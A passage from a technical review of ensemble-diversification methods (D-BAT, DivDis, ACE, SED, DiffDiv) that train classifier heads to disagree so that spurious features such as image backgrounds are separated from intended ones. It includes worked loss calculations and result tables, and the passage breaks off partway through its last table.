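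Benoit and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. In the proof, D-BAT switches to the reversed rule as soon as the unlabelled data include the strips, but in the experiments its boundary turned gradually. A small neural network that could draw curved boundaries behaved similarly. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, the second D-BAT network misclassified labelled points, while the DivDis-Seq network did not. The original DivDis, which trains its heads together, also found the vertical rule at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed it at 1, though the proof does not cover joint training.

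The jump in the proof comes from an assumption that every model gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. D-BAT's penalty is then infinite wherever the two models agree, so the reversed rule wins whatever the penalty's weight α. With ordinary probabilities, the weight matters. At r = 0.5, the source covers two quadrants and the target covers four, so source points are twice as dense in the labelled quadrants. Suppose the first model is certain and a flexible second model gives the correct label probability p in those quadrants. Its loss there is proportional to

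−2 ln p − α ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 2/(2 + α). With α = 1, p is 0.67 and the model keeps the correct label. Above α = 2, it contradicts its own training labels. On paper, then, a small α should let D-BAT work on balanced data.

### The same mismatch on images

D-BAT failed on images even with a small α. Benoit and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pictures that pair a digit with either a vehicle or a coat or dress. In the labelled pictures, the two halves were perfectly correlated. They varied how often the halves conflicted in the unlabelled pictures, and tested the networks on pictures whose halves conflicted half the time.

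D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. At other mix rates, accuracy on digits and vehicles fell by up to 30 percentage points. As the mix rate approached 0, every method's accuracy fell towards chance, which is unavoidable when the two rules never conflict on the unlabelled data.

The first experiments used large penalty weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. Benoit and colleagues then tried other weights and found that larger ones generally did better. Even when they picked the best weight for each mix rate, D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Training more models didn't make up for the mismatch either. One likely reason the calculation for the square fails here is that a network can recognise individual pictures, so it can contradict the first model on the unlabelled ones while still fitting the labelled ones.

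The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where hair colour is the label and gender the unintended feature. These are average accuracies:

| Method | Mix rate 1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its expected mix rate, but at the other rate D-BAT scored only 1.8 points lower and DivDis-Seq only 1.3 points lower. D-BAT was also no better than DivDis-Seq at a mix rate of 1, where its penalty should have given it the advantage. The 30-point drops are therefore good evidence that the mismatch can do serious harm, but not of how much harm to expect on ordinary photographs.

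To address this problem, Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the mix rate and blending the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a mix rate that suits the penalty.

### How ACE selects examples

Daniels and colleagues proposed another approach, ACE, in September 2025. The developer gives only a lower bound on the mix rate, such as "the rules conflict on at least 10% of the target". ACE then trains the heads to disagree on that share of the examples and leaves the rest alone.

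With two heads and two classes, each target example has four possible pairs of answers. The heads disagree in two of them, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and Daniels and colleagues call the set of examples with either one of these pairs a disagreement group, so there are two such groups. With more heads, each combination in which at least two heads differ forms a disagreement group.

For each batch of N target examples, ACE goes through these steps:

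1. It computes the probability of each disagreement from the heads' current predictions. For (0, 1) this is p₁(0) × p₂(1), and for (1, 0) it is p₁(1) × p₂(0).
2. It multiplies N by the lower bound for each group and rounds down to get k, the number of examples to select for that group.
3. It selects the k examples with the highest probability of (0, 1), and likewise for (1, 0).
4. It treats the selected pair of answers as if it were the correct pair of labels, and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to both heads.

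In symbols, the penalty is the average over the target examples of

m₀₁ [ −ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1) ] + m₁₀ [ −ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0) ]

where m₀₁ and m₁₀ are 1 for examples selected for that group and 0 for all others. The developer adds this to the source loss with a weight.

The labels in step 4 are hardened pseudo-labels. They are "pseudo" because they come from the network's own predictions, and "hardened" because a probability of 0.6 becomes a target of 1. Hardening addresses a problem with DivDis, which an undecided head can satisfy. Under ACE, a head that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every selected example, and the loss approaches zero only as the head becomes certain.

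Self-training of this kind can reinforce its own mistakes, especially early on, when the two heads are nearly identical and the ranking means little. Daniels and colleagues therefore start with a lower bound of zero and raise it by the same amount each epoch (one pass through the training data), so the first disagreements involve only the few examples on which the heads already differ most. In their tests, the schedule substantially improved ACE with a bound of 0.5 when the true mix rate was low, and helped only a little with a bound of 0.1.

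### One update on eight photographs

Suppose a batch contains eight unlabelled photographs of birds, and class 1 is "waterbird". The developer sets the lower bound at 0.5 and splits it equally between the two groups. Each group's bound is then 0.25, which selects 8 × 0.25 = 2 photographs.

| Photograph | Head A, probability of 1 | Head B, probability of 1 | Probability of (0, 1) | Probability of (1, 0) | Pseudo-labels for A and B |
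|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | None |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | None |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1 and 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 and 1 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 and 1 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.21 | None |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 | None |

The loss for a selected photograph is the negative logarithm of its probability in the relevant column. It is −ln 0.56 = 0.58 for photograph 3 and −ln 0.30 = 1.20 for photograph 6. The average loss over the four selected photographs is 0.81.

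Gradient descent then moves each head's score in proportion to the gap between its probability and its pseudo-label. On photograph 3, head A's score rises by 0.20 units and head B's falls by 0.30. On photograph 6, where the heads barely differ, A's score falls by 0.45 and B's rises by 0.45. The other four photographs don't directly affect this part of the update.

D-BAT would penalize the heads most on the photographs that ACE ignores. The heads agree confidently on photographs 1 and 2, so labels drawn from their predictions would differ with a probability of only 0.14. The D-BAT penalty is therefore 1.97 on each, the highest in the batch. If photograph 1 shows a waterbird on water, both true rules give the same answer, and D-BAT is pushing one of the heads away from it.

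ACE makes the same kind of mistake if the bound is too high. Suppose the bird and its background conflict only in photographs 3 and 5. ACE still has to select four photographs, so it also trains the heads to disagree on 4 and 6.

### When one kind of conflict is rare

An equal division between the two groups doesn't suit most realistic data. Landbirds on water make up about 40% of the Waterbirds-CC target data, and waterbirds on land make up about 10%. The two shares are 49% and 1% in CelebA-CC, where blond men are rare, and 47% and 3% in the two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. If a total bound of 0.5 were split equally, ACE would have to assign 25% of the CelebA-CC photographs to a group that contains 1% of them.

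Daniels and colleagues therefore also have a version with one bound for all the disagreement groups. This version can fill the same places with examples from any group, so nearly all of the selected examples can belong to one group. In the batch of eight, it would select the same four photographs, but in another batch it could select four of the same kind.

The choice between the two versions greatly affected accuracy. Separate bounds did better on the three datasets with balanced groups, and the combined bound did better on the three without balanced groups. Daniels and colleagues used the version that suited each dataset. A developer with unlabelled data would have to guess both how common the conflicts are and whether they are balanced.

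### When the true rules have the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues compare the losses by checking whether the true concepts get the lowest possible penalty, which would make the loss a proper scoring rule for the task. Otherwise, some other pair of heads gets a lower penalty, and successful training would lead away from the true concepts.

D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, because any example on which the true concepts agree adds to the penalty.

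For DivDis, the answer depends on how common each class is. Let a be the share of target examples on which the first concept equals 1, and b the share for the second. The mutual information is zero only if the concepts are independent, and independent concepts differ on a share

r* = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

of the examples. DivDis is therefore proper only when the true mix rate equals r*. The converse holds too. The mix rate is always a + b − 2P(both are 1), so if it equals r*, then P(both are 1) must be ab, which is the definition of independence for two-valued concepts. The proof covers only the mutual information. The DivDis term for class shares also penalises the true concepts if the developer expects the wrong shares.

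With balanced classes, r* is 0.5, but on unbalanced data it can be very different. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for two of their datasets at five mix rates.

| True mix rate | r* on CelebA-CC | r* on MultiNLI-CC (two classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The value of r* rises with the mix rate because changing the mix rate also changes the mixture of groups, and so the share of each class. On CelebA-CC, DivDis is exactly proper at a mix rate of 0.75 and nearly proper at 1. This may be why DivDis-Seq did as well as D-BAT on Benoit and colleagues' CelebA-CC data when the rules always conflicted. DivDis is furthest from proper when conflicts are rare.

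ACE is proper whenever the lower bound for every group is no higher than that group's true share. The true concepts then disagree with certainty on at least as many examples as ACE selects, so their penalty is zero. If a bound is too high, ACE has to select some examples on which the true concepts give other answers, so their penalty is above zero. ACE is therefore proper over a range of mix rates, whereas DivDis and D-BAT each require one exact value.

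The proof treats the target as a single fixed set, but in training ACE selects examples from small batches, and the number of conflicts varies from batch to batch. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target examples. With a combined bound of 0.1, ACE selects six examples from each batch. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than six conflicts. In those batches, ACE would train the heads to disagree on examples where they shouldn't. A bound somewhat below the true mix rate is therefore safer.

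A proper loss may still fail to identify the true concepts, because other pairs of heads can tie for the lowest score. ERM is an extreme example. It is proper because the bird and background rules both fit the source labels perfectly, but two copies of the background rule fit them just as well. None of the three losses is strictly proper, meaning that none gives the true concepts a lower score than every other pair.

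ACE with a low bound leaves many such alternatives. At a bound of 0.1, two heads can both follow the background and disagree on only a tenth of the photographs because of something unrelated, such as the lighting. If they disagree confidently and in the required directions, their penalty is zero. A higher bound rules out this pair but still allows systematic splits, such as two heads that swap between following the bird and the background depending on brightness. Those heads disagree on the same photographs as the true rules, so ACE gives both pairs the same score. Daniels and colleagues describe properness as necessary but not sufficient for finding the right concepts, assuming that training can search all possible models. In practice, the result depends on which of the equally scored pairs gradient descent reaches first.

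Another theoretical gap concerns the step from counting disagreements to a loss that a computer can minimise. A count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it directly, and researchers replace it with a smooth penalty. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, examined such replacements. The quantity they want to maximise is

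α × (share of target examples on which the new model contradicts a reference model) − (error rate on the source)

D-BAT has the same aim, with the earlier network as the reference. A smooth penalty is Bayes consistent if minimising it, with no restriction on the model, also maximises this quantity. Marchant and colleagues proved that two penalties from related work are not consistent in general, and they note that D-BAT's penalty has not been proved consistent. They also designed a penalty that is provably consistent. Their experiments used it to bound a model's error and to detect harmful changes in data, so whether it would produce better diverse heads is untested.

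### Results from rare to constant conflict

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets with complete correlations: the quadrant problem with four tight clouds, digits paired with clothing, digits paired with vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-class MultiNLI-CC. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 and compared DivDis, D-BAT and two versions of ACE, with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They mainly scored methods by accuracy on both concepts, such as the bird and the background in Waterbirds-CC, and reported the gain over ERM, averaged over three random seeds.

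ACE beat the earlier methods only when its bound was valid and fairly close to the true mix rate. If the bound is above the mix rate, ACE forces false disagreements. If it is far below, ACE trains on only a few of the available conflicts and accepts many wrong pairs. A single bound can be valid for many mix rates, but neither bound suited the whole range of mix rates. DivDis and D-BAT were also sensitive to the mix rate, as the proofs predict.

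The worst-group results were better than the theory predicts. On the three realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 was roughly the best method across the range of mix rates, even though that bound is too high for a mix rate of 0.1 or 0.25. The schedule may explain this, because the bound starts at zero and is still valid early in training. The researchers could keep a version of the network from that period if it had the lowest validation loss.

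On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis's heads were more accurate on the intended concept than on the unintended one, although both concepts fit the source labels and ERM tends to learn the unintended one. A test that scores only the bird head therefore makes DivDis look better than a test that scores both heads.

The comparison may have disadvantaged D-BAT. D-BAT trains separate networks, so Daniels and colleagues gave each network half of the total training epochs. They tuned the penalty weights at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, where D-BAT's assumption is wrong. They report that the best weights changed little with the mix rate in early experiments, but acknowledge that they had no principled way to tune D-BAT's weight without target labels.

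### Waterbirds with counterexamples

The original Waterbirds has 240 labelled photographs that break the correlation between bird type and background. Such counterexamples make diverse heads less necessary. When Lee and colleagues added more counterexamples to the labelled digit-and-vehicle pictures, DivDis's advantage over standard methods shrank, and it disappeared once source and target had the same mixture. Counterexamples also create a difficulty, because a head that follows the background can no longer fit every label.

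Daniels and colleagues ran this test without the schedule. The table shows each method's accuracy when both heads trained on the bird labels.

| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

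ACE's clearest advantage is on backgrounds, where the version with a bound of 0.5 beat DivDis by almost 18 points. Its 3.2-point lead in the worst group is much weaker evidence, because DivDis had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. A developer who only wants a bird classifier would see little difference between the two.

With a bound of 0.1, ACE scored 14 points lower than DivDis in the worst group on the bird task. Bird and background conflict in about half the target photographs, so that bound is valid but very loose. A cautious bound can therefore hurt performance, even though the proof applies equally to every valid bound.

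In a second version of the test, the researchers trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels. Background accuracy rose to 94.8% for ACE with a bound of 0.5 and to 92.4% for DivDis. D-BAT changed the most, and its accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. D-BAT trains its second network to contradict the first, so the quality of the first network's rule limits the second, and the background labels probably gave the first network a much cleaner rule.

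All of these results come from ACE's developers, who disclose that the company Aligned AI partly funded the work. As of December 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have tested ACE, including on data with an unknown mix rate.

### Estimating the mix rate

A developer who cannot guess a good lower bound on the mix rate can try several and compare the validation loss, which includes the ACE penalty on held-out unlabelled target examples. The penalty on selected examples should stay low as the bound rises towards the true mix rate, and then increase.

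Suppose that two heads have learned the true concepts, always give the right answer a probability of 0.99, and are given 100 photographs with a mix rate of 0.25. With a bound of 0.25, ACE selects the 25 real conflicts, each with a loss of −2 ln 0.99 = 0.02. With a bound of 0.3, it also has to select five photographs on which the concepts agree, each with a loss of −ln(0.01 × 0.99) = 4.62. The average loss over the selected photographs rises from 0.02 to 0.79, and with a bound of 0.5 it is 2.32. Averaging matters because ACE selects more photographs as the bound rises, which would increase the total loss by itself.

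In real training, the heads adapt to whichever bound the developer sets, so the increase is less sharp. Daniels and colleagues tried many combinations of a total bound and a minimum bound per group on their four image datasets, then smoothed the results into an estimate of the validation loss for each combination. The estimate showed the mix rate very clearly for the two datasets of paired pictures and moderately well for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

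Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound whose estimated loss was still in the lowest 20%, a procedure they call ad hoc. It worked reasonably well, but they had set the 20% threshold using the true mix rates and the test accuracy, which a developer would not have. A suitable threshold therefore exists for these four datasets, but the same one may not work on others.

The estimate also measures something slightly different from the mix rate. A low validation loss means the heads can disagree consistently on that share of new examples. If they have learned to disagree about lighting, the loss can stay low even when the bound is too high for the bird and background rules.

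The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since each bound requires another training run. Daniels and colleagues suggest that a future method could set the bound during training, by detecting unfamiliar examples or measuring the network's uncertainty. Such a detector would have to distinguish a waterbird on land from a waterbird on water taken with an unfamiliar camera, because both photographs are new to the network, but the rules conflict only on the first.

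## Finding examples on which heads can disagree

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all assume that the developer already has unlabelled examples on which the rules conflict, but often the developer has none. The developer may not know where the classifier will be used, or may have only target photographs that have the same correlation as the source data.

Any substitute examples must combine features in ways that the source lacks, such as a waterbird in a forest. They also must not carry an irrelevant mark that identifies them as coming from outside the source, since the heads could use that mark to disagree instead of the features.

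The second requirement is easy to break by accident. *LGCount* (2026), a method for counting objects in photographs, needs training pictures that contain two kinds of object. The simplest way to make one is to join two real photographs, but this leaves a visible seam that helps predict the right answer and has nothing to do with the objects. Heads trained to disagree on pictures made this way could also use the seam.

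Small changes to the training examples tend to fail the first requirement. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the simplest version, which adds noise to the training inputs and makes the members of an ensemble differ on the noisy inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues instead searched around each training input for the small change that made two networks disagree most. This worked in two dimensions but not on images, because deep networks are so sensitive to tiny pixel changes that one causing disagreement almost always exists. The second network can then satisfy the penalty without learning a new feature.

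Four other sources are more promising.

| Source of examples | New combinations of features | Risk of an irrelevant cue | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data from the place of use | Whatever occurs there | Depends on how different the images look | Access before training |
| Data from another domain | Only if the correlation is weaker there | High | A related dataset |
| Hard examples in the training set | Only the counterexamples already there | Low | Nothing more |
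| Generated images | Depends on the generator | Visible flaws in the images | A generator and a way to judge its output |

### The cost of a poor match

The D-BAT experiments compare the first two sources. Replacing unlabelled test data with data from elsewhere lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0% on digits and vehicles, and from 93.1% to 88.8% on Camelyon17. These losses are easier to judge as a share of D-BAT's gain over standard training.

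| Dataset | Gain with matched data | Gain with other data | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 41.9 points | 36.1 points | 86% |
| Digits and vehicles | 23.3 points | 8.0 points | 34% |
| Camelyon17, better of two networks | 12.8 points | 8.5 points | 66% |
| Camelyon17, two networks averaged | 11.0 points | 5.0 points | 45% |

A network can't learn to tell cars from trucks from an unlabelled picture of a frog, but the penalty on that picture still discourages it from relying on the digit, so it has to learn about vehicles from the labelled pictures. More of the gain may have remained with clothing because the other garments look more like the coats and dresses in the labelled pictures, which makes it harder for the heads to disagree just by detecting something other than a coat or dress.

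The Camelyon17 comparison is more realistic. The labelled images used to choose the settings came from the same validation hospital in both cases, so the difference comes from the unlabelled images. Unlabelled data from another hospital clearly helped, even though they were a poorer match. It is uncertain how far this carries over, since Benoit and colleagues found that the best unlabelled data depend on the learning algorithm and vice versa.

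### Hard examples inside the training set

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without a second dataset. Their method, SED, trains several models on the same labelled data and pushes them to disagree on the examples that they find hard. Each example n in a batch receives a weight

αₙ = lossₙ / (average loss in the batch)²

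where lossₙ is the cross-entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The numerator gives hard examples more weight. Squaring the denominator keeps all the weights low early in training, when the models get nearly everything wrong and a high loss says little about the example. The average weight in a batch is exactly one divided by the average loss.

| Stage | Losses on four examples | Average loss | Weights |
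|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 |
| Late | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 6.4 |

In the late batch, the fourth example has 16 times the weight of the first. SED multiplies each weight by D-BAT's agreement penalty for a pair of models and adds the result to the ordinary loss. Training treats these example weights as constants, so it can't lower the penalty by changing them.

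The hard examples keep their labels, so the ordinary loss and the penalty conflict on them, which does not happen on D-BAT's unlabelled images. The ordinary loss trains every model to predict the label, while the penalty trains the models to disagree. If two models disagree on an example, at least one of them is wrong, so a strong penalty risks making the models invalid.

A more basic limit is that SED needs counterexamples in the source data. In Waterbirds-CC, the background predicts the label of every labelled photograph, so no photograph is hard because its bird and background conflict. The hard ones are probably blurred or unusual in some other way, and disagreement on them does little to make a model use the bird.

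SED did fairly well on the original Waterbirds, which has 240 counterexamples. With four models, its averaged prediction had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, against 78.3% for both DivDis and D-BAT and 72.0% for standard training. SED did this without the unlabelled validation images that DivDis and D-BAT had to disagree on. DivDis still produced the best single model, at 87.2% against 83.5% for SED's best.

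### Reducing the number of comparisons

Comparing every pair of M models takes M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five models and 1,225 for fifty. SED picks one random pair per batch and applies the penalty only to that pair. It also trains only the last two layers of each model, on top of a frozen pretrained network.

With five models, one pass through the data took 53 seconds when the penalty used a random pair and 585 seconds when it used all five. Fifty models took 2,189 seconds per pass, about 41 times the 53 seconds for five, although Rubinstein and colleagues describe the amount of computation as constant in the number of models. The time spent on the penalty may be constant, but every model still has to classify each batch because the weights depend on the averaged prediction.

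### Results on ImageNet

The researchers trained on all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs and tested on two harder collections. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The unlabelled images for DivDis and D-BAT came from ImageNet-R itself. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged prediction and of the best single model on each collection.

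| Models | ImageNet, averaged | ImageNet-A, averaged | ImageNet-R, averaged | ImageNet-A, best model | ImageNet-R, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, standard training | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| 5, new seeds | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 37.9% | 44.9% |
| 5, varied training settings | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% | 38.5% | 45.4% |
| 5, DivDis | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% | 35.8% | 40.8% |
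| 5, D-BAT | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| 5, SED | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 50, varied training settings | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 38.5% | 45.6% |
| 50, SED | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 39.0% | 45.8% |

SED clearly improves the average. But in the last two columns, the best SED model is hardly better than the best of several models trained with different settings, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants one head with a better rule. The models seem to make different mistakes, which cancel when averaged, but none of them seems to find a much better explanation of the labels.

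It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement on hard images. When the penalty included all five models at every step, the averaged accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 42.4% to 37.6%, no better than a single model. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that random pairing sometimes creates diversity even without the penalty.

Unlabelled images from the test collection did not help DivDis or D-BAT either. DivDis reached 41.8% on ImageNet-R when it used ImageNet-R as its unlabelled data, and 45.2% when it used ImageNet-A. D-BAT scored the same with both. Unlabelled data that closely matches the test data therefore does not guarantee a gain, at least with 1,000 classes, a frozen backbone and no single known shortcut.

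Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement between the models to recognise unfamiliar images. SED did this better than the other ensembles, but the version that best recognised corrupted photographs no longer explained the labels, with an accuracy of 1.0% on ordinary photographs. Its five models gave five different answers to almost every image.

### Blurred training images

One way to avoid the conflict between label and penalty is to alter the training images and drop their labels. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for satellite photographs, with five heads on each frozen backbone. They wanted alterations that made five independently trained networks disagree but left the rough layout of the scene visible. Rotating the images by 90 degrees barely affected the networks' confidence.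 Noise affected it a lot but distorted the images, so the researchers chose blur.

During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the labels of the sharp images and spread their predictions apart on the blurred ones. With three backbones, this improved recognition of photographs from another collection, raising the AUC from 95.1% to 97.1% for one type of network and from 91.3% to 92.1% for another. Accuracy on the original task changed by no more than about 0.1 points.

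These heads could disagree without learning different concepts. Blurring an image of a waterbird on water leaves both the bird and the water in place, but a head could detect the blur, an obvious irrelevant cue, and answer differently for that reason alone. Doing so might even help it to recognise unfamiliar images. The result is therefore good evidence that the heads can help recognise such images, but not that they can separate a bird from its background.

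### Images from a partly trained generator

A generator can in principle supply the missing combinations. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, DiffDiv, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, which they presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. DiffDiv uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step.

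The researchers trained the diffusion model only on images in which every feature matched the label. In one dataset, the colour, shape, size and orientation of simple figures all predicted the class. The generator nevertheless produced figures with new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in the training data. To count them, the researchers used a nearly perfect classifier trained on figures with every combination, and they distinguished three stages:

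1. In the "burn-in" stage, many images have new combinations, but they do not yet look like the real data.
2. In the "originative" stage, fewer images have new combinations, but the figures look right.
3. In the "exact" stage, the generator reproduces the training data closely, including the correlation, and new combinations become rare.

A plausible explanation is that the generator learns what colours and shapes look like before it learns which ones always occur together. Scimeca and colleagues cite other evidence that diffusion models can represent features separately, but they demonstrate the middle stage by experiment rather than deriving it. Its timing also varies a lot between datasets. They used generators trained for 100 passes through the data for the figures, 800 for the UTKFace set of faces, and 1,200 for CelebA.

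For each dataset, DiffDiv generates 3,000 images once and does not filter them. An ensemble of 100 networks then trains on the real labelled images, with a penalty for agreeing on the generated ones. The researchers tried five penalties, including DivDis's mutual information and the L1 and L2 distances from the ensemble's average prediction. For comparison, they trained the same ensembles with real images that break the correlation.

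They tested each network on sets in which only one feature matched the label, and took the feature with the highest accuracy to be the one the network used. Without a penalty, all 100 networks used the shortcut, which was colour for the figures, ethnicity for UTKFace and pale skin for CelebA. The table shows the share that used another feature when a penalty was added.

| Penalty | Figures, real / generated | UTKFace, real / generated | CelebA, real / generated |
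|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% / 4% | 29% / 6% | 1% / 1% |
| Mutual information | 14% / 6% | 6% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| KL divergence | 9% / 11% | 24% / 6% | 0% / 4% |
| L1 distance | 9% / 11% | 38% / 23% | 14% / 8% |
| L2 distance | 16% / 7% | 37% / 17% | 12% / 9% |

Generated images did about as well as real ones on the figures and on CelebA, but much worse on UTKFace, where the share of networks that changed their rule, averaged over the five penalties, fell from 27% to 11%. Yet the diversity of the ensembles' predictions was almost always within 5% of its level with real images. Ensembles can therefore show similar amounts of disagreement even when the share of networks that change their rule differs greatly.

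Scimeca and colleagues conclude that their method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". The table does not support this for the ensemble as a whole, because at least 77% of the networks still used the shortcut in every test with generated images. Some of the others may have changed very little, because a network counts as using age if it scores slightly higher on age than on ethnicity, even if both scores are close to chance. Average accuracy on the features that the networks had ignored rose by only 0.5 to 8.2%.

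The ensembles also became less accurate on data like the source. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 65.9% with generated images and the L1 penalty, when guessing would give about 50%. With mutual information, accuracy did not fall, but no network changed its rule either. Keeping only some of the networks recovered part of the lost accuracy.

DiffDiv still relies on some real data, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by training and checking ensembles with real images that break the correlation. A developer without such images would have to guess the strength. The stopping point is easier to choose without them. Scimeca and colleagues found that the useful stage brought a large increase in diversity with a small loss of source accuracy, and neither measure requires target labels. But finding that stage means training an ensemble for every candidate generator.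 The stopping point also changes the share of new combinations, which matters because each disagreement penalty suits a particular mix rate.

### Whether generated examples add information

A generator trained only on the source data can't add information about the target beyond what those data contain. Its images depend on the data, random noise and the design of the network. The generator contributes a bias about which features can vary separately. This may be enough, because the heads don't need correct labels for the generated images, only images on which their rules differ. The bias is useful if the generator happens to separate colour from shape, as a person would.

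The bias can just as easily repeat the original problem. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) examines an existing method that alters faces to look older. The method added dark patches to some women's chins, because beards and age are correlated among the men in the data. Heads that disagreed on such images would learn little about how age differs from facial hair.

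A generator pretrained on a much larger collection brings in outside information, since its training images may show forests, lakes and birds in many arrangements. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses such a generator to repaint backgrounds. One network finds the labelled object, another traces its outline, and a diffusion model fills in the rest of the picture from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Another network learns to give similar features to the same object on different backgrounds, and then trains with Group DRO.

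The full method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for standard training. But Group DRO already reached 91.6% when trained on the original photographs, and 89.6% when trained directly on the repainted ones without the matching step. The full method's advantage over Group DRO was larger on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading surroundings, where it scored 81.7% against 67.1%.

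This method trains one classifier instead of a set of diverse heads, and it requires the developer to know the intended rule in advance, which diverse heads are meant to make unnecessary. The developer supplies that rule by telling the software to keep the bird and repaint everything else. The repainted photographs could still serve as unlabelled examples for DivDis or ACE, but a developer who can specify the object this well has less need for either. Repainting also wouldn't help with a chest drain that nobody had noticed.

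Other methods add the missing knowledge through a "teacher". *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) generates altered images that are meant to change a classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the intended feature changed. If it did not, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label, so the classifier learns to ignore the alteration. The teacher can be a person, but in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) it is usually a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer facing a complete correlation would not have such data. That paper also includes a teacher that accepts images at random, a useful control because it separates the effect of the judgments from the effect of having more images.

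*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets up a stricter test of such methods, using a version of Camelyon17 in which the hospital predicts the tumour label in every training image. The test images are balanced, so a classifier that recognises only the hospital gets half of them right. DiffDiv has not been tested on medical images in this way, and the hardest images it has been tested on so far are faces.

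For text, a language model can play both roles. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) addresses the task behind MultiNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It first finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one label. A language model then rewrites examples containing those phrases so that the correct label changes, which leaves each phrase with conflicting labels. The method doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases in advance, but its new information comes from the language model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and any mistakes in those judgments enter the training data as wrong labels. Using the rewritten sentences only as unlabelled examples for disagreement would avoid those wrong labels, though the heads could still learn to recognise the language model's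 style.

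## What limits the explanations that heads find

Even if a developer has ideal target data, with photographs of every combination of bird and background and no irrelevant cue, two heads that fit the source data and disagree on these photographs can both be useless. Pagliardini and colleagues hoped that a "spread-out" set of models would cover the whole space of valid rules, so that one would be close to the intended rule. The proof by Benoit and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that diversity alone can't guarantee this.

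### Seven diverse heads and no good one

In the proof, a head is a string of answers, one for each target point, and a flexible network can produce any string. For n points, there can be 2n − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half the points and none is right on more than half. The table shows this for the seven heads from the earlier example, where the correct labels are 1111.

| Head | Points it gets right | Points on which it agrees with 1010 |
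|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 2 |
| 1010 | 2 | – |
| 0101 | 2 | 0 |
| 1100 | 2 | 2 |
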